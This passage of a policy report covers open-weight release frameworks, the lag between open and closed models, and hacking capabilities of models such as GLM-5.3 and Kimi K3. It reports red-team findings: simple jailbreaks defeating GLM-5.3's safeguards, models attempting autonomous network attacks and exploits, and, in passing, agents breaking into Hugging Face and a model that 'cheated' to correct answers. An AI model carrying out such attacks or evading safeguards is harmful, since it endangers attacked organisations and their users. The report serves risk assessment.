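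The comparison probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because nobody gave those models the same harmful training. The absolute result could be too low, since a real attacker might have got more out of the model than OpenAI did with small training sets and simple tools. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited METR to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days.

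OpenAI had also cut some kinds of biology text in gpt-oss's training data by about half. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut.

Comparing models with each other also cannot show whether all of them are approaching a dangerous level together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on the test of laboratory know-how. OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach High or beyond in small steps.

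### DeepSeek's tiers and Z.ai's zones

DeepSeek has made the comparison with other models a standing rule. Its release policy of December 3, 2026, the "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and AI systems escaping human control. In each area, evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. For published weights, the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't count as safeguards. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the policy.

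DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed ones. It does this separately in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model with unremarkable overall scores can still be in the top tier for hacking.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
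|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, risk-reduction measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

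A red line is an outcome DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. At L2, the company is supposed to prefer risk-reduction measures that still work after release. If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The people who run the safety tests must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. But DeepSeek decides for itself how much margin is enough. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to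 publish its full analyses of top-tier models, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important decision.

Both tier boundaries also move as other companies' models improve. When closed models improve, a model that DeepSeek placed in L3 can drop to L2 without becoming any safer. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker model of its own as L1, where the policy calls for no red-line analysis.

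The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 has three zones instead, based on how much risk remains after safeguards. In the green zone, developers can publish the weights if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone removed the model's refusals or trained it for harm. In the yellow zone, they restrict or stage access, for example by hosting the model while they evaluate an open release. In the red zone, they suspend the release. Tse and colleagues use comparisons with closed models mainly to decide how much testing a model needs. A model that surpasses the best closed models gets the heaviest testing and outside audits.

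The two schemes can therefore give conflicting ratings to the same model. A model that leads the world in some risk area but could do little harm there would be L3 for DeepSeek and might be green for Tse and colleagues. A model slightly weaker than an already dangerous public one would be L1 for DeepSeek but red for Tse and colleagues. The zones are better protected against a falling standard, but they require the harder judgement of how much harm the model could do and how much society could absorb. The framework gives developers no formula for estimating either.

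### How the standard drifts

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares the model with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists possible baselines, including human performance, the technology available at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Some companies compare themselves with their rivals. GovAI found clauses in company policies that let a company weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently state whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

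A baseline that includes models a rival has not yet published is especially risky. In the two-period example, with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, publishing at once is worth 4 and waiting to find out is worth 8. Suppose the developer expects a rival to publish an equivalent model in the second period, whatever anyone has learned by then. The second period is then worth 2 on average (a benefit of 10 minus an expected harm of 8), no matter what the developer does. Publishing now adds another 2 from the first period, so it is worth 4, while waiting is worth only 2.

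If two developers each expect this of the other, both publish immediately and the result is 4. It would have been 8 if both had waited and then published only a safe model. The unilateralist's curse requires somebody to misjudge the danger, but here both developers judge it correctly and care about everyone's welfare. They get the worse result because neither trusts the other to wait.

This happens only if the developers distrust each other a good deal. If a developer thinks its rival will publish regardless with probability r, waiting is worth 8 − 6r, which is less than the 4 it gets from publishing only when r is above two-thirds. A believable promise could be enough to keep both waiting. If being first also brings in customers, less distrust is enough to make them publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same danger, that each company may behave recklessly partly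 because it expects its competitors to.

The standard can also drift without any race. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 5% to the current level of risk. Ten such releases could raise the original risk by as much as 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Each one passes because the developer measures it against the level left by the previous release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that developers must not base decisions about open-weight releases on comparisons with earlier ones, a practice it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

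Drift happens with closed models too, but if companies discovered that they had all let their safeguards slip, they could tighten them on the models they host. Each release of open weights is permanent, and it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. If all ten releases had to stay no more than 20% above the original risk, the first three would pass, with a combined increase of about 16%, and the fourth would fail because it would bring the increase to about 22%. A developer could, for example, test how much better people do with the new model than with the technology available in 2023. Such tests become harder to run over time because search engines and ordinary software increasingly have AI built in.

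Another remedy is a limit on total risk, which has to be stated in terms of actual harm because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But GovAI observes that absolute risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk, and nobody has good figures for the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. Companies usually rely instead on capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High level, which at least don't change when a competitor releases a model.

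Both remedies face the same objection. Once an equivalent model is public, withholding another does not prevent the harm, and users lose whatever the new model does better. A developer that holds back a harmless improvement because the total risk is already too high is penalized for somebody else's decision.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks marginal-risk reasoning because it "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". If three companies publish equivalent dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, so none appears responsible for the harm. That is a good reason not to use marginal risk to assign blame, but it doesn't show that a fourth company would protect anyone by withholding an equivalent model.

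### What counts as an equivalent

The objection is sound when the public model is equivalent, but similar benchmark scores are not enough to establish that. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only thing that mattered, though they acknowledge that models may also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune and in how often they make things up. Kimi K3 needs dozens of AI processors. A model with the same scores that ran on a laptop would give many more people the capability, even though comparing scores would show no marginal risk.

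A closed model isn't equivalent to an open-weight one, because its host can still ban users or switch it off. OpenAI reasonably used o3 in its comparison as a rough measure of what a determined person might get out of a closed model by tricking it. But OpenAI can't cut off access to gpt-oss as it could with o3.

It is also hard to find out what the best public model can do. The strongest one for a particular kind of misuse may be an obscure derivative that no laboratory has tested. Casper and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of models and the cost of tests that involve fine-tuning each one. When evaluators don't know the full baseline, they usually overestimate how much danger a new release adds, as probably happened with gpt-oss.

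Developers should give no weight to an equivalent model that they only expect a rival to publish, except perhaps when the rival's release is certain and close. Otherwise two cautious developers can each publish because they expect the other to.

Under those conditions, a relative test can cover models that add nothing to what people can already download and run. A developer loses little by publishing such a model, however dangerous the existing ones are. A model that goes further should have to meet an absolute limit, because its release adds to the total risk. DeepSeek's tiers roughly follow this division, since a red-line analysis begins once a model matches the best open one. The main weakness is that L1 is based on capability, so a weaker model that is much cheaper to run could pass without the extra analysis.

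Small steps past the best public model could add up if each were near the limit of what tests can detect. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined trend calls for a different threshold, and 程 reports that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. No company can track the total risk well alone, because most of the models that contribute to it belong to others. If a review finds that the total has risen too far, developers can hold back the next model, but everyone else still has to deal with the ones already published.

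## How long a capability stays behind closed models

Holding back a model keeps its capabilities out of public hands only until somebody publishes an equivalent. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from two to ten months, partly because researchers tested different skills and counted between different dates.

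### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, evaluators test a new open-weight model and then find the first day a closed model scored at least as high. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from several years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

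On December 3, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. That figure is the age of the best public capability on a given day, so it grows daily until a better open-weight model is released. Neither number measures how long the public will wait for the newest closed capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on December 3, and the lag for that level will be known only when an open-weight model reaches it.

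The lag also depends on the end date used. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had sold access to the model since October 23, which would make the lag 52 days. But Moonshot could have withdrawn the model until it published the weights on November 4, so that date is better for studying irreversible releases.

Measuring the lag this way understates the wait for any skill that the open-weight model narrowly misses. When Kimi K3's weights came out in July, it was 95 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on April 23. If GPT-5.5 could do something that K3 just failed to do, the public had to wait for a later open-weight model. If that model was K3.1 Pro, the wait was 195 days.

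The scores are also uncertain. The research group Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, 151.6 points on its index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 would have matched K2.6 more than eight months earlier if the true score is at the bottom of that range, while a score at the top would put K2.6 ahead of the closed models then on sale. The range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because the closed models' scores have similar ranges and may be off in the same direction. Averaging the lag over several releases is still safer than relying on one model.

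### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the comparison for models released since January 2026 and found a slightly larger gap of 8 points.

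Other estimates cover hacking. AISI compared models on its own cyber tests in July 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index built for hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers both hacking and general ability.

| Estimate | What the researchers tested | Lag |
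|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
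| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

The measured lag between closed and open models depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on a famous test.

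Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. But every model in CAISI's comparison scored 95% or more on three mathematics competitions. Tests that easy can't show a lag, and including them in an average makes the models look closer than they are.

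Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. On AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

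A model can be close to the frontier in general and far behind in one subject. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, but it did much worse than American models on the exploit-writing test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

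Researchers can disagree even about how long past lags were. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which compares each generation of models on benchmarks from its own time, concludes that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o came out. Raschka gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a lag of only 71 days in July 2024, which dates back to the day GPT-4o was released. The chart starts in May 2024, so the true lag on that index may have been longer.

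These differences make it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the gap had narrowed over two years to four to eight months, and AISI's hacking tests show further narrowing up to July 2026. But the gap grew slightly on Epoch AI's general index, and *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Three to seven months is a reasonable working estimate for 2026. The upper half of that range is the safer assumption for long, difficult tasks, which matter most for serious misuse.

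### When the capability fits on a home computer

Publishing the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro lets anyone who can rent dozens of AI processors run it. People with an ordinary gaming computer get the same capability later. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, by spring 2027 home computers will be able to run models as capable as the best closed models of spring 2026. But small models might take longer to match closed models on long hacking tasks, since even the largest open-weight models lag further behind on those.

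Renting is getting cheaper as well. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument on two opposing cost trends. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching that level again drops quickly.

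Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's closed Grok 4 had less than seven months earlier, using about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Grok 4 probably used more compute than it needed to reach that score, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. K2.5 used about one eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, which scored a little higher than both, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative too.

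Toner concludes that policies need different tools for two kinds of target. A frontier target is whoever has the most capable system at the moment, and governments can pursue it by watching the few companies that can afford clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, however old or small the model that has it. Toner argues that export controls on chips help somewhat with frontier targets but are no use against someone with eight graphics processors in a basement.

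Toner compares the spread of AI capabilities to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Dangerous uses of AI in biology and hacking are mostly fixed-capability problems. For these, keeping one model's weights private delays the spread of the capability. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer because society can use it to prepare. She supports keeping new models private for this reason, but not trying to stop the spread indefinitely.

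The length of the lag depends on whether a handful of companies keep releasing the weights of their best models. On December 3, 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese developers had all kept their weights private, the public would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

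### What lengthens and shortens the lag

Chips are the most obvious constraint, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of computing capacity shipped since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. This gap has not held Chinese developers back by years, probably because repeating an advance takes much less computing than making it. Tighter export rules could still lengthen the lag by leaving them less capacity for training and experiments.

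Distillation gives a company some of the benefit of the leader's spending, but only once the company has access to the leader's model. A closed developer can therefore slow its rivals by restricting who may use a new model. It is hard to tell how much this would help. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users in April 2026, and Z.ai had a model with similar hacking abilities within five months. But OpenAI also put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April, and AISI found that it had made a comparable jump, so Z.ai's speed doesn't prove that restricting access is useless.

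Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed developers to gain a clear technical advantage from online reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps improving from live user feedback. A company whose model runs on other people's machines sees much less of this feedback. It attributes the long-term gap more to economics than to ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

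The measured lag can change with how long closed developers wait to release their models, even if open-weight developers are catching up at the same speed. If a closed developer finishes a model in January and starts selling it in May, an open-weight model that matches it in July appears to be two months behind instead of six. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 but did not offer it through its API until April 2025, so a lag measured from the API release is almost four months shorter than one measured from the announcement.

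Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. Developers of open-weight models may have done so too, so nobody outside the companies can tell how far apart the best internal systems of open-weight and closed developers are. The public dates are usually good enough for estimating when criminals will get a capability. They are less useful for judging how much warning society could have had, because a developer that reported a dangerous capability when it first appeared in the laboratory would give society months more to prepare.

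### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of the estimates

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build complete, working cyberattacks on software without human help. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, the range AISI gives, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026.

The open-weight models of early summer were far behind closed models. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2, published in June, could build attacks from known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and gave more points for more powerful attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

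Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. A model can also have the same kind of ability as another without performing equally well. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is less clear-cut, because it depends on the starting date. Counting back from the model's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from the estimate's publication gives March or April.

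The stronger evidence came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with better defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, on November 4. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview and presumably at least as good at hacking, which suggests that the public had an equivalent of Mythos Preview by that date at the latest. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, while public models have become better at hacking.

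The projection was therefore about right, but AISI had good reason to warn in July that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. It had matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to closed models from before March 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had recorded. If those advances had depended on a method rivals didn't know, or on more computing than they could get, the older lags would have been a poor guide. One correct forecast with a four-month window doesn't rule out the same problem for the next jump.

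More precise forecasts are even riskier. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close on that index in October, scoring below only Claude Opus 5.5. But on the index Raschka used, the best open-weight model was still three months behind on December 3.

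## Which risky capabilities published models already have

An open-weight model can match a closed one in a dangerous skill without enabling just anyone to do harm with it. The model may be too big for most people to run, or the harm may also require something no model can supply, such as a laboratory.

Developers have lost the chance to withhold a dangerous capability when four conditions hold:

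1. Somebody has published the weights of a model that has the capability.
2. The model's safeguards don't stop people from using it.
3. The people who might do harm can run the model, on their own machines or on rented or stolen ones.
4. The harm doesn't depend on another scarce input, such as a rare material or years of practice.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them or restore safeguards on other people's copies. Access to hardware and other inputs can still change. Cheaper computing lets more people run a model, but a government can also make a dangerous material harder to buy. A scarce input may be the only remaining barrier to harm.

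The conditions are useful only when applied to one level of skill at a time. "Hacking" covers everything from writing a fraudulent email to breaking into a well-guarded bank's computers, and the answer for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Scams, short tasks and small networks

Fraudulent emails and scam scripts are at the bottom of the scale, and all four conditions hold for them. Criminals who wanted AI for this work used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen API keys from other criminals. A threat analyst at the security company Halcyon said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that they can build their own with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. They don't need a model that large, since one that runs on a laptop can write a convincing email.

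GLM-5.2 can also solve short technical problems like those security professionals work on. The AI security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model did best on the short tasks, solving three that required several steps and a new plan when the first approach failed. But it completed none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios and reached no goal in open-ended research on real software. It often completed reconnaissance or an early break-in but got no further. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 had roughly the technical depth of closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but was less reliable and much less able to sustain its work over long tasks.

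GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI was less critical of GLM-5.2, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". AISI found similarly weak safeguards in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more tries.

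A capable novice still has to combine short tasks into an attack. Models began to do this themselves with Kimi K3. In July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI had K3 attack the simulated 32-step company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately planted way through.

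Even a one-in-ten success rate may be good enough for a criminal, who can attack many companies and needs only a few attempts to succeed. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The same assessment also tested K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model then tries to build an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, averaged 20.

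### The release of GLM-5.3

On August 14, eighteen days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model had become good at hacking. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this skill had "developed faster than we expected".

The surprise was only partial. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting the flaws as well, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Z.ai's own results, which Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared with those for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, show the difference between the two skills:

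| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. Even there, it had more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores in two months.

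Z.ai achieved all of this improvement by further training GLM-5.2, which it had already published in June. Anyone with a copy therefore had the same starting point, though few have the training environments, computing power and expertise to repeat the work. Testing GLM-5.2 before its release would not have shown how well it could hack after more training. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, it would have withheld only the results of the extra training.

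Z.ai instead delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. The safeguards included filters for dangerous prompts, checks on what the model was doing, and training to refuse harmful tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are built into the weights. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

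The company argued that the release would help defenders, particularly small teams and volunteer programmers without access to Mythos 5. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more.

Reactions were divided. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed a release of weights for safety reasons before. Wagner was close to the matter, since Concordia AI published its risk framework with Z.ai three months later. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described the model as potentially useful to companies that want a cheaper way to check their systems, and as a problem if criminals adopted it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned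 on August 17 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing model, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in August, but K3 is a different model, and the article's only hacking scores for GLM-5.3 came from its developer, Z.ai.

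Z.ai published the weights on August 28. According to 凤凰网科技, the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement is unlikely to apply to any criminal gang. Hugging Face soon listed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

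CAISI reported on September 17 that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own tests. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Mythos version tested was Mythos Preview, from April (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026).

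Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise a rival's weak safeguards. But Irregular, whose results are harder to attribute to rivalry, found no refusals when it tested the published weights.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how, in those three, the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built new routes through the network, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts. GLM-5.2 had completed no scenario of this kind. OpenAI's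 closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a different test.

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly missed GLM-5.3's improvement at building exploits. On October 2, it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 V8 tasks, each scored from 0 to 16, and the model averaged 0.61, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The records showed that on 32 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades its answers, so any exploit it wrote for those tasks scored zero.

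The institute changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, then ran both models again. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that tier on one task, and GLM-5.2 did not reach it on any.

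A regulator who saw only the first result would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was safer than its predecessor, but an attacker who found that the model performed badly could have adjusted the same settings. The institute therefore warns that a particular test may miss an ability the model has, especially when users can change the tools around it.

These tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Japanese institute ran V8 without the sandbox, a barrier that keeps code in one part of the browser away from the rest of the computer. In a real browser, the sandbox might stop an exploit that succeeded in the test. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen fixes or even finished exploits during training. In a separate test, Irregular found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful searches for flaws that Irregular examined. In some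 of those runs the memorised code supplied an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made.

Whether a model worked out an exploit or remembered it matters less for known flaws than for new ones. A criminal attacking an unpatched computer can use the exploit either way, but a model can't remember a flaw that nobody has found. Mythos Preview was so alarming in April because it could find such flaws. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it to find ways of taking over a computer remotely, and by the next morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. It also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Z.ai's list of 2,400 flaws suggests that its models can find new ones too, but the independent tests of GLM-5.3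 are much stronger evidence that it can exploit known ones.

### Hardware, money and a way in

GLM-5.3 is far too big for an ordinary computer. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits for each of the model's 753 billion weights. A copy that small must be heavily compressed and would probably perform worse than the version the researchers tested.

Attackers can rent the machines, however, and they don't need them for long. Running all 41 of the Japanese institute's tasks took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679 in fees, or about $97 for each of the seven cases of arbitrary code execution, including the cost of the failures. Epoch AI spent roughly $1,000 per exploit when it used GLM-5.3 to attack versions of Firefox for which security fixes were public but had not yet reached users. That price would not deter a ransomware gang, though it might deter a teenager.

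An attack also needs a target with the right weakness. To exploit a known flaw, the attacker must find someone who hasn't installed the fix. An attack on a browser needs a way past its sandbox. Models were given a first foothold in the simulated networks, but a real attacker has to get one by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. Defenders can make all of these inputs harder to get, but none is scarce enough to stop an experienced criminal. The condition on other inputs therefore holds for attacks on weakly defended organisations, but only partly for attacks on well-defended ones.

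### Biology: answers and attacks

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use a biological weapon. Steven Adler, who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, predicted in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that other developers would soon match Claude Opus 4, and worried that one of them would publish its model's weights. Anthropic had tested a DeepSeek model earlier that year and found that it had few if any guardrails on sensitive biological tasks but was not yet highly capable.

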